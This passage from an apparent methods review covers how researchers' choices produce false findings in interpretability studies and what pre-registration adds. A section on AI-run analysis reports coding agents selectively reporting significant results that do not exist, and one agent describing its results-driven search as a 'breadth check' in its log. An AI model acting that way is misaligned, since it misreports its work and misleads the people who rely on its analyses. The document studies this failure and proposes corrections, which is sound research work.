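Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, but if the test activations vary only in the first coordinate, this similarity is 1. The similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test texts, and probe B, trained on that kind of text, is almost always correct on those texts. Because the formula needs probe B, it can't be used to predict transfer to a kind of text that nobody has labelled.

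Ying and colleagues then separated general directions from ones that worked on only one kind of statement, and steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each on 1,024 factual questions. The narrow directions raised the log odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These are changes of about 5% and 7% in the odds, so neither kind of direction had much influence. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones that causally affect the model's answers. If so, a probe could detect truth across many kinds of text without the model having a single truth mechanism.

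### What a failure means

Some failures come from the test itself. For example, every reply may already be calm without steering, or the steering may be too weak for the new texts. Once the researcher has ruled out such problems, a failure can mean three things.

| Result on the new texts | Interpretation | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is high for agitated texts with short sentences and low for calm texts with long ones | The label is wrong | Vary calm and sentence length separately and see which one the reading follows |
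| The direction works in stories and advice but has no effect in recipes | The claim has a narrower scope | Vary one property of the texts at a time to find where the effect stops |
| A different direction, found in recipes, controls calm there | There may be several mechanisms | Ablate and patch each direction in both kinds of text |

If the label is wrong, the causal result still holds, because the direction still changes the output. But the researcher has to relabel the direction, as with the evaluation probe that detected benchmark layout.

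A causal claim that holds only for some kinds of text can still be mechanistic for those kinds. For instance, the grammatical-number circuit in Pythia-1B failed when an adverb followed the phrase. The claim is therefore limited to certain sentences, but the circuit can still be the mechanism for them.

Two probes can differ even when the model uses one direction throughout, so evidence for several mechanisms has to include interventions. As a first check, Karlekar and colleagues suggest applying the context part from the wrong context to each text and measuring the loss of accuracy. In artificial data built on real GPT-2 activations, the loss was near zero when all contexts shared one concept direction and large when their directions conflicted. But this check measures only how accurately the concept can be read from the activations. Showing separate mechanisms for calm would require interventions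 in which the story direction carries the effect of soothing text in stories but not in recipes, and the recipe direction does the reverse.

### Stating the scope before the test

Before testing a feature on new kinds of text, researchers need to say where they expect steering to have the claimed effect and where they don't. Otherwise, they can count success on recipes as confirmation but explain away failure by saying that the claim was only about conversation, so the test could never count against the claim.

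Pearl and Bareinboim observe that "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". Researchers look careful when they warn that their results may not generalise, but the warning doesn't commit them to any assumption that critics could test.

For the calm direction, such a statement might be that patching the calm reading from soothing requests into tense ones will account for at least a third of the total effect in English emails, stories and advice, regardless of sentence length. It might also predict a weaker effect in Spanish and make no prediction for code. A failure in long emails would count against the claim, while a failure in code would only help show where it holds.

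The most useful new texts separate things that occurred together in the original data. Sofroniew and colleagues built their calm direction from stories about characters who feel an emotion, so good tests would include calm text with no character, such as plain safety instructions, and characters who speak calmly while planning something violent. Many more stories would be easier to assemble, but they would preserve most of the original pairings.

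## How do researchers' choices produce false findings?

Stating a claim's scope in advance settles only one of the choices in a feature study. Researchers often make many of the others after seeing some results. Even if they act honestly and have a good reason for each choice, they can report an effect that doesn't exist.

### The choices in a feature study

Suppose a team tests whether a calm direction makes a model's replies calmer, and the first result is disappointing. The table lists choices the team might then reconsider.

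| Choice | A reasonable-sounding change |
|---|---|
| Concept | Call it "reassurance", because that describes the replies better |
| Prompts | Drop the arithmetic questions, because their answers have no tone |
| Feature | Try another SAE feature with a similar label |
| Layer | Move later, because the concept may not have formed yet |
| Strength | Turn it down, because some replies repeat themselves |
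| Metric | Replace word counts with ratings, because word counts miss calm phrasing |
| Judge | Change the model that rates replies, because its ratings look wrong |
| Model | Leave out the smallest model, because it writes badly anyway |
| Examples | Print the replies that show the effect most clearly |

Any of these reasons could be correct, but the team looked for them only because the result was disappointing. If the first judge had given high scores, nobody would have checked its ratings. The team is therefore more likely to correct mistakes that hide an effect than mistakes that create one.

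This can happen even if the team runs a single test. The team might read the replies, notice that those to advice requests changed most, and test only those. With different replies, it would have chosen a different test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that such choices multiply. Two options for each of the table's nine rows give 2⁹ = 512 versions of the study.

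### How often chance alone succeeds

Suppose the direction has no effect at all, and the team tests it at 20 layers and 10 strengths. At the usual 5% threshold, the expected number of settings that pass is

20 × 10 × 0.05 = 10

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use a standard formula for the chance that at least one test passes, which here becomes

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

where m is the number of independent tests. The chance passes one half at 14 tests and exceeds 99.99% at 200. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so 200 settings might be worth only 20 independent tests, which would bring the chance down to 64%. The expected number of passes would still be ten, but they would tend to come in clusters. Several neighbouring layers that all pass can therefore look like a real layer profile when they share one lucky error.

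Searching an SAE's dictionary involves far more tests. Suppose a researcher divides each feature's measured effect by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that measurement. If a dictionary has 16,384 features and none has any effect, the best score will be about four standard errors above zero. A feature chosen in advance would score that high by chance about once in 30,000 tries, so the winner looks overwhelming to anyone who doesn't know about the search. (These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors.)

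### Why the winner shrinks on new data

A measured effect is the true effect plus a chance error, and picking the highest measurement favours settings with lucky errors. Suppose all 200 settings truly raise a reply's calmness by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. The best of 200 independent measurements will average about 4.7:

on the prompts used for the search: 2 + 2.7 = 4.7

on new prompts: 2 + 0 = 2

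If the true effect were zero, the winner's measured effect would fall from 2.7 to zero. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error, so the first figure would drop to about 3.4. The shrinkage is also smaller when the settings really differ a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be the best setting.

The audit by Wu and colleagues found the same shrinkage. The selectivity of the chosen neurons, measured by d′, fell from about 6 to about 2 on new examples. d′ is the gap between a neuron's average activation on texts with and without a concept, divided by the spread within each group. If the activations follow bell curves, a d′ of 6 means that a text with the concept practically always activates the neuron more than one without it. At 2, this happens about 92% of the time. Forcing a selected neuron to a fixed value also damaged the output without introducing the concept,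 whereas adding a direction did introduce it.

### When the ranking rule decides the answer

A second result from the audit shows a kind of selection that testing on new data can't reveal. In animal brains, neurons that respond to number often have a bell-shaped response that peaks at one number. Wu and colleagues looked for number neurons in 17 language models by giving each model the sentence "The number is n" for n from 1 to 40.

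With neurons ranked by their linear correlation with n, none of the top neurons in any model was bell-shaped. Their activations all rose or fell steadily with n. With neurons ranked by how well a quadratic curve fitted, which allows for a peak, bell-shaped neurons made up between 0% and 43% of the top 30, depending on the model. Bell-shaped neurons were rare in Qwen models and common in Llama, Phi and Mistral.

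For example, a neuron with activations 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 for the numbers 1 to 5 has a linear correlation of exactly zero with the number, so the linear ranking puts it at the bottom. This low rank results from the ranking rule, not chance. The best neurons from the linear ranking still had correlations of 0.68 to 0.98 on held-out numbers. They did respond to number, but the ranking rule had selected them for the shape of their response.

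The choice of ranking method also changed the results for language-specific neurons. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the model's predictions, ablating the "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese text more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the "English" neurons hurt English text more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by activity instead, ablating each language's neurons hurt that language more in seven of nine models. By these counts the asymmetry disappears, though Wu and colleagues say it flips. The apparent growth of steerability with model size in the audit also depended on measurement choices.

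The choice of metric can determine which label for an SAE feature scores best. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes one feature that received five labels from five random draws of example texts. The labels' simulation scores, which measure how well a model can predict the feature's activity from the label, ranged from −0.47 to 0.53 and averaged 0.05. The label with the best simulation score scored worst on detecting which texts activate the feature, while the label with the worst simulation score tied for best on detection.

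### Separate data for choosing and testing

The most direct remedy for a lucky winner is to split the prompts before the search, settle on the winner, its metric and its judge, and then test it once on the held-out part. This fails if information from the test data reaches the search, for example because paraphrases of the same prompt are in both parts. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this leakage and distinguish it from selection, because correcting for the number of tests doesn't repair it. The test prompts also become part of the search if a team sees a poor result, changes the layer and tests on them again. And if calm texts have short sentences throughout the dataset, the held-out test can't reveal that the winner tracks sentence length instead of calm, because both parts share the pattern.

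### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

Sometimes there is too little data to split. A permutation test on the maximum then shows whether the best result is better than a search would find by chance:

1. Run the whole search and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels "calm" and "not calm" among the texts.
3. Compute new directions from the shuffled labels, try every layer and strength again, and record the best score.
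4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. Count how many shuffled searches did at least as well as the real one.

If 29 of 999 shuffled searches produce a best result at least as strong as the real search's, p = (29 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.03. Each shuffled search includes the same neighbouring layers, so the test accounts for their similarity. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 200 settings a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00025. This is stricter than necessary when the settings are closely related.

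The test accounts only for choices that each shuffled search repeats. If the researcher had already changed the judge after seeing the results, the shuffled searches would not reproduce that choice. Shuffling also breaks the link with every difference between the two piles of text, so a significant result could come from sentence length. The estimated effect of the winning setting is still too large, because the test corrects only the p-value. The test also takes a lot of computation in steering experiments, since 1,000 searches of 200 settings require 200,000 rounds of text generation.

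### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A researcher who wants a list of features rather than the single best one may accept a few mistakes if most of the list is right. The false discovery rate is the expected share of mistakes in such a list. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the best-known way to control it in 1995. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with kq/m, where q is the tolerated rate. The list includes every feature up to the last one whose p-value is at or below kq/m.

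Suppose five features have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.21 and 0.60. With q = 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three features pass. Only the first would pass with the Bonferroni correction.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied another method, called knockoffs, to an SAE on Pythia-70M. The aim was to find features that carry information about whether a film review is positive. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features and generated an artificial copy of each. A copy should have the same relationships to the other features as the original, but no link of its own to the labels. A classifier then used all 1,024, and each real feature got the score

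W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

For a feature with no information, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. Enkhbayar chose the lowest cut-off t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

and 129 features passed.

The guarantee holds only if the copies match the real distribution of the activations, but Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, and SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero. The 10% is also an average over repeated studies, so more than 13 of these 129 features could be false. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the tested features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can also fail because there is too little data or because another feature carries the same information. The method tests only for association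 with labels, so a feature that passes may have no effect on the model's output.

### Reporting every setting

Researchers can also show the results for all the settings they consider defensible. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* for the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name in GPT-2 Small. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published options for finding and evaluating circuits, and summarized each circuit by its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

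Of the 7,561 combinations of choices that produced a circuit, 41.1% gave a large circuit in early layers and 28.5% a small one in late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The choice of metric mattered most, but pairs with the same metric still differed 59.4% of the time.

The two most common statements, which Mahale says contradict each other, could both be true if the few strongest connections are late and a larger circuit adds many early ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. These figures also depend on the mix of settings, and one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the circuits because the others more often failed to produce one. The 73.2% figure therefore describes this grid of settings, not the chance that two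 researchers would disagree.

Reporting a full grid of settings prevents a researcher from hiding the ones that failed, but someone still has to decide which settings to include, and the grid can't show which of them is right. Readers can't easily reconstruct the missing settings. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations of how an input would have to change to alter a model's decision. Cherry-picked explanations usually looked ordinary, because results often varied more between random seeds than between honest and selective reporting.

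### Random examples

A single well-chosen example can mislead readers. Wu and colleagues print two stories that Llama-3.1-8B wrote while they steered it towards Paris. At a steering strength of 0.2 times the activation norm, the story describes a woman drinking coffee and looking out at the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35, the model repeats "Parisian" over and over. Either story alone would give the wrong impression of the method.

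A fairer practice is to fix the operating point, select replies with a random number generator and print every reply selected. Small random samples still miss rare failures. If 5% of replies are broken, a sample of ten will contain none of them 60% of the time.

### AI agents that search for features

Until recently, the time it took to run an analysis limited how many a researcher could try. In an experiment reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an AI agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and choose one to report.

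Agents can also search for concept features. Tan and colleagues asked ten agents to find the best SAE feature for a concept among 131,072 features, for 20 combinations of concept and layer. The agents could write their own test texts and see which features they activated, but never saw the texts and prompts used for scoring. The table compares the best agent on each measure with features experts selected.

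| Measure | Best agent | Expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the concept from similar texts | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Steering replies towards the concept | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |
| Overall | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 85.56 |

The expert features had an advantage on the first measure because the benchmark's makers had checked them on the same texts they later used for scoring. This advantage doesn't explain the gap in steering.

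Searching more widely made little difference. Claude Opus 5 tested about 80 features per task and scored 65.4 overall, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested about 14 and scored 65.0. Misreading the evidence did more harm. For Portuguese, Opus 5 submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to an English sentence (4.50) than to its Portuguese version (3.81), and steering with it produced no Portuguese. In another task, Opus 5 rejected a "cat" feature after finding that it also responded to "copycat". The benchmark exposed the Portuguese mistake because it tested each choice on new texts. A reader of an ordinary study might see only the agent's own report.

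### False positives from AI-run analysis

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often coding agents report effects that don't exist. They simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". The four agents they tested reported a significant result at rates ranging from 54% of trials for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% (97 of 99) for GPT-6-Luna.

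The individual analyses were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the same code on new datasets with no effect, it gave a significant result only 4.1–5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. The false positives came from choosing which analysis to report. If the 18 outcome measures were independent, testing each just once would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time.

An agent's description of its own work doesn't reliably show whether it reported results selectively. In a test on real survey data, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it described the search as a "breadth check" that was not driven by results. Agents sometimes corrected for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because they had seen the data before choosing which tests to count.

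Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value. They run the agent again on many random subsamples of the data and compare how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks good (a₁) and when it doesn't (a₀):

corrected p = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

In the survey example, the original p-value was 0.0123. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, and accounting for this difference raises the p-value to about 0.03.

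On the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. Part of this reduction comes from a cautious default in the 19 of 99 cases where the agent never chose the original analysis again, which left no corrected estimate. The correction detected a moderate effect only 49.5% of the time, whereas a test chosen in advance would have detected it 78.8% of the time. The correction also assumes that the user wrote the instructions without looking at the data.

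Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested for false positives by shuffling each column of a dataset, which removes every real relationship between columns. They asked an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets, 100 times each on the real and on the shuffled data. On shuffled data, the agent sometimes tried several tests and based its answer on the lowest p-value. On six of the real datasets, the full set of runs did not support a "yes", but at least one run on each of the six gave that answer. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was helped little, since on shuffled data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the results of the repeated runs.

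Users can push agents towards selective analysis. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes company experiments in which an agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days. The effect of assigning agents an opinion is less certain. Miao and colleagues told agents to hold particular views, such as being for or against immigration, and the agents tended to report results that fitted those views. Another AI checked the reports for major errors, and 86% passed. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the pattern for immigration with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Yet GPT-6-Luna was the agent that found an effect in 97 of 99 trials where none existed, so it still selected striking results even though an assigned opinion didn't sway it.

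Apart from the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, these studies used ordinary tables of data, not a model's activations. An agent that searches layers, strengths and features for the best steering result can select in the same way, usually from many more settings. Unlike a researcher's memory, its logs can record every setting it tried.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using agents to try to refute claims. An agent could look for prompts on which the calm direction fails, or for an unrelated direction that works equally well. If it finds a counterexample after hundreds of attempts, researchers would need to test that on new data too, because a long search can produce failures by chance as easily as successes.

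## What does pre-registration add?

Held-out tests and corrections for the number of tests both depend on an accurate account of what the researchers tried. Readers usually have to take the researchers' word for this. With pre-registration, researchers record their hypotheses, analyses and decision rules in a dated plan before they see the data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper.

A pre-registered plan separates exploratory work, which searches for a hypothesis, from confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. A study of the calm direction needs exploratory work to find the direction and a good layer, then confirmatory work to test whether that direction carries the effect of soothing text at that layer.

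### Pre-registrations and registered reports

A pre-registered plan can be too vague to help. A plan that says only "Steering towards calm will make replies calmer" leaves the layer, strength, prompts and judge open, so the researchers can still pick whichever combination works. FORRT, a group that promotes open research practices, warns that a registration without an analysis plan gives no protection against p-hacking (choosing among analyses to get a significant result).

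A registered report also changes when the journal decides whether to publish. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, the researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can still add exploratory analyses afterwards. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and over 300 journals now offer it, though *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces a prototype to a parapsychology journal in the 1970s.

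Pre-registration is rare in AI research. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes them as small initiatives with few submissions.

### Evidence from psychology and medicine

*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compares 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

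Nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random, so something other than the format may explain the difference. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, or to retest findings they already doubt, and either would lower the share of positive results. The ordinary papers came from a search for the phrase "test the hypothesis", so they may not be typical. Even if the format did cause the difference, it combines a fixed plan, early review and guaranteed publication, and we can't tell from the figures which of these mattered.

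Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, better isolated the effect of a fixed plan by leaving out registered reports. They compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics and found almost the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%. The pre-registered studies more often had a sample size calculated in advance (55% against 23%), and their samples were larger (a median of 216 against 116). This comparison isn't an experiment either, so these differences may arise because researchers who pre-register are more careful to begin with. The team also counted only results for registered hypotheses in the pre-registered studies, but nearly all reported results in the others.

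An earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz, which grouped registered reports with ordinary pre-registrations, found positive results in 64% of pre-registered studies and 79% of the others. Together, the studies suggest that registered reports change what journals publish, but the evidence that a pre-registered plan alone does so is weak.

Medicine has more experience with registration, because the main American registry of clinical trials opened in 2000. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. These figures show why it is useful to have a public list of trials, which lets people notice the unpublished ones. They don't measure how much registration changes the results researchers report.

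### A prediction that reversed

Interpretability researchers have begun to register predictions too, and many of those predictions have failed. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) tested a prediction about holonomy in Gemma 2 2B. A small arrow carried around a loop in activation space can return slightly turned. Holonomy is the amount of turning, here divided by the area of the loop. Richards predicted more of it in planes spanned by two active SAE features than in planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature.

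The plan fixed 390 passages of text, the analysis and a smallest effect of interest, which was a 25% increase. It also fixed what each result would mean:

- if the whole 95% interval lay above the threshold, the data would support the prediction;
- if it lay below, the data would refute it;
- if it included the threshold, the result would be inconclusive;
- if the planes weren't comparable, there would be no verdict.

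Before collecting the main data, Richards found that the sample size was based on measurements from the wrong place in the model. Richards corrected the plan once, using only passages set aside for pilot work, and recorded the change.

The planes with two active features had 26% less holonomy, with an interval from 14% to 36% less (on the logarithmic scale, −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149). This refuted the prediction, because the effect was in the opposite direction, though it was not clearly as large as the one Richards had set out to find.

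Without a registered plan, Richards could have presented the reversal as the original prediction, and readers would have had no way to tell. Registration doesn't show why the result reversed, though. In later checks, differences in how the measurement stretched and sheared the arrows explained about 40% of the variation in the gap, so the reversal might partly reflect the measurement rather than the features.

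### A probe for unchosen plans

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model represents the option it is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B-it read a description of a small maze with two opening moves and had to name the better move. Sion then applied a probe to the activations just before the answer to identify, from six candidates, a location on the path the model did not choose. The probe scored only if it was right in both of two related mazes, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 1/6 × 1/6 = 0.028.

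Sion registered the probe and four baselines, then opened a sealed test set once. The probe was right on 2.0% of the 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, was right on 19.5%. The plan required the probe to beat all four baselines, and it beat one. The failure was expected, because the probe had already scored 3.0% against 15.6% in development. A researcher without a plan might have redesigned the probe at that point and never reported the failure.

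In exploratory work after this failure, Sion found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even locations that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen move. The probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the rejected path.

For a follow-up, Sion designed pairs of mazes in which the correct answer, one of two candidates, switched from one maze to the other. The original rule again counted a pair only if both answers were right, and took chance to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But suppose a decoder knows nothing and always gives opposite answers in the two mazes. Half the time it gets both right, and otherwise it gets both wrong:

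chance of success = 0.5, not 0.25

Under the original rule, every simulation of such a decoder counted as a discovery. Before recording the new activations, Sion replaced that rule with one that scored each maze separately against 0.5. The follow-up's accuracy was 0.521 (p = 0.18), which is not clear evidence of a signal. Sion labels this result exploratory. The rule change affects only the follow-up, not the comparison between 0.020 and 0.195.

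### A rule that would have missed the known case

In the steering-grid study, strengthening a "disclaimer" feature in Qwen made the model write like a contemplative philosopher. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen wanted to know how many other features cause such a switch, so they fixed an automatic rule and applied it to 50 features, generating 12,000 replies. The rule flagged a feature if its usual vocabulary disappeared under steering while the text stayed fluent.

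The registered rule flagged one feature, whose "fluent" text was a string of words separated by commas. After Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a check for repetitive text, the rule flagged none. But it would have missed the switch that prompted the search, because the usual vocabulary became more common there, appearing in 97.9% of replies, and the text was too surprising to pass the fluency measure. They therefore don't estimate how common such switches are. They could have found the problem before registering the rule by trying it on the example they already had.

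### The ledger in "Natural Ungrokking"

Li and Sreedhar (2026) give the fullest record of pre-registration in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained small language models (11.5 million parameters) that learned, then lost, the rule that a girl's name takes the pronoun "she". In one run, accuracy on the test sentences was 0.94 at step 925 and near zero by step 3,500, although the training text still contained examples of the rule. They registered 42 predictions about when this happens and whether editing the training text can cause or prevent it.

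| Group of predictions | Passed | Failed | Couldn't be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules survive in two kinds of text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A theory that ranks rules by their support in the text | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing a rule's support | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring a rule's support | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All other groups | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

A prediction couldn't be scored if a measurement didn't meet its preconditions, or if an edit to the training text also damaged unrelated abilities. Li and Sreedhar had also listed seven results that would count heavily against their claims, and two of those results occurred.

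The table makes it easier to judge Li and Sreedhar's main claim, that one statistic of the training text predicts which rules survive. The four predictions in the first row are evidence for it, as are the experiments that removed a rule's support, but both predictions of the more exact theory failed. The registered method for counting support found no girls' names in the web text because of how the tokenizer split them. This may partly explain the failures, and the exact relationship between support and survival is still unknown.

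### Who holds the record?

In all four studies, the researchers kept the plan in their own code repositories, which they have since made public. Li and Sreedhar marked theirs with a version tag, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point to a version dated 23 July 2026, before the first record of their screen. Readers can inspect these histories but can't be sure of the dates. Git, the usual software for such repositories, accepts whatever date the author's computer supplies, and authors can rewrite the history before publishing it. Van den Akker and colleagues instead registered their plan with the Open Science Framework, an independent site that dates each registration itself. Their main analysis departs from the plan by leaving out hypotheses that predicted no effect, and readers can check this because the site holds the original.

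None of the four studies registered a test of whether a direction mediates a model's normal behaviour. They tested a geometric property, a probe, the effects of steering and the effects of training data.

### A registration for the calm direction

The plan below is for a test of mediation. It assumes the team has finished its exploratory work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and chosen layer 16.

| Item | Entry |
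|---|---|
| Claim | When a soothing message makes the reply calmer than a tense one does, at least a third of the difference passes through the calm direction |
| Direction | The difference of means between stories about calm and stories about other emotions; the team deposits the vector with the plan |
| Layer | Layer 16, at the last token of the prompt; the team reports other layers as exploratory |
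| Strength | Patching copies the calm reading from the soothing message; steering at 0.05 and 0.10 of the activation norm is a secondary test |
| Outcome | Calmness from 0 to 10, rated by a named version of a judge model with a fixed prompt |
| Controls | The same patch along 100 random directions, 20 directions from shuffled labels, and directions for politeness and sentence length; a patch of the whole activation |
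| Held-out texts | 400 new pairs of messages: emails, complaints, advice requests and safety questions, written by someone outside the team after registration |
| Held-out models | Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, each with its own direction, layer and verdict, chosen without the held-out texts |
| Smallest effect of interest | One third of the total effect |
| Exclusions | Only pairs in which an unpatched reply is empty or a refusal; broken patched replies stay in and count as no change |
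| Checks before any verdict | The judge agrees with people on at least 90 of 100 replies, and soothing messages raise calmness by at least 2 points |
| Main assumption | The patch works through parts of the model that are active on normal text; if holding later components to their natural ranges removes over half the effect, the team claims control and not mediation |
| Support | The whole 95% interval for the share lies above one third, and the share exceeds those of politeness, sentence length and 95% of the other control directions |
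| Refutation | The whole interval lies below one third |

Any other result is inconclusive. Suppose soothing messages raise calmness by 5 points on average, so a third of the effect is about 1.7 points. If the change from patching has a standard deviation of 3 points across pairs, the standard error with 400 pairs is 3/√400 = 0.15 points. The interval extends about 0.3 points, or 6% of the total effect, on either side. A measured share of 45% would give an interval of about 39% to 51% and support the claim, as long as the controls give the expected results. A share of 36% would be inconclusive, and 20% would refute the claim.

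The plan should also list what the team tried beforehand, including prompts and models it dropped. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks for this history because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to work best. The held-out texts protect against a lucky choice of layer or direction, but not against a choice of outcome that favours the claim.

The claim covers single messages in a chat, and a different setting would need its own test. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the same steering in chat and in agents that use tools. To reach half of the maximum effect as an agent, Gemma-3-12B needed 62% of the steering strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more.

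### Predict, intervene, validate

A registration like this one tests a single direction in a few models. The Predict-Intervene-Validate procedure, which Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposed in 2026, tests whether a mechanism holds across a whole population of networks. It has three stages:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register the criterion for success, and only then generate the test data. Test the prediction on networks that played no part in developing it.
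2. **Intervene.** Change the proposed mechanism directly, for example by editing weights or holding a value fixed, with controls and several strengths.
3. **Validate.** Test the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, small recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The mechanism concerned dimensions of that state that don't depend on the input. On 300 new networks, the blind prediction had an AUC of 0.97. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of the networks it flagged were true cases, and it flagged 92.0% of all true cases. Editing the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. If those 160 tests were independent, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%, which would produce no failures about 5% of the time.

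Of the 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 also failed to meet the registered thresholds, so the procedure doesn't pass every hypothesis. A false hypothesis could still pass by chance, which is one reason for the later stages.

These results don't show how well the procedure would work on language models. Researchers can train 300 small recurrent networks cheaply, but not 300 copies of Claude. For concept features, they could instead take 300 directions in one model, use each direction's readings on ordinary text to predict whether patching it will change the reply, register the predictions, and then run the patches. Accurate predictions would show that the method works across concepts in that model, but not that it works in other models.

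### Objections

**Pre-registration is useful even though experiments on models are easy to rerun.** Rerunning the same code on the same prompts mostly repeats any lucky choice behind the original result, and being able to run many experiments makes it easier to search for a good result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* describes a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked several models that seemed to agree. A pre-registered test is also easy to run, because the team only has to write new prompts and repeat the experiment once.

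Some mechanistic claims take a lot of testing to settle. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) finds that researchers can use a pilot study to predict how much testing a claim will need, so they can register a planned amount of testing along with the claim. The share of claims still unsettled is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of testing, so halving that share takes four times as much testing.

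**Researchers can write the plan after seeing the results.** This is harder to rule out for language models than for human subjects, since a team can download a model, run the whole experiment in an afternoon and then register the plan. An independent registry proves when the team filed the plan, but it can't prove that the team hadn't already run the experiment. A stronger safeguard is to test on something that didn't exist when the team registered, such as a model released later or, as in the calm plan, prompts that an outsider writes afterwards.

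**Researchers can still explore after registering a plan.** Sion's most informative findings came from exploratory work after the registered test failed. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the two formats about equally novel and creative, and the registered reports more rigorous. These ratings cover only published papers, so they can't show whether the format deters people from attempting unusual projects. Researchers who have tried registration report more stress and longer projects, though Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that these researchers still recommend it overall. Researchers taking a first look at a new model have little to register when nobody has a definite hypothesis yet.

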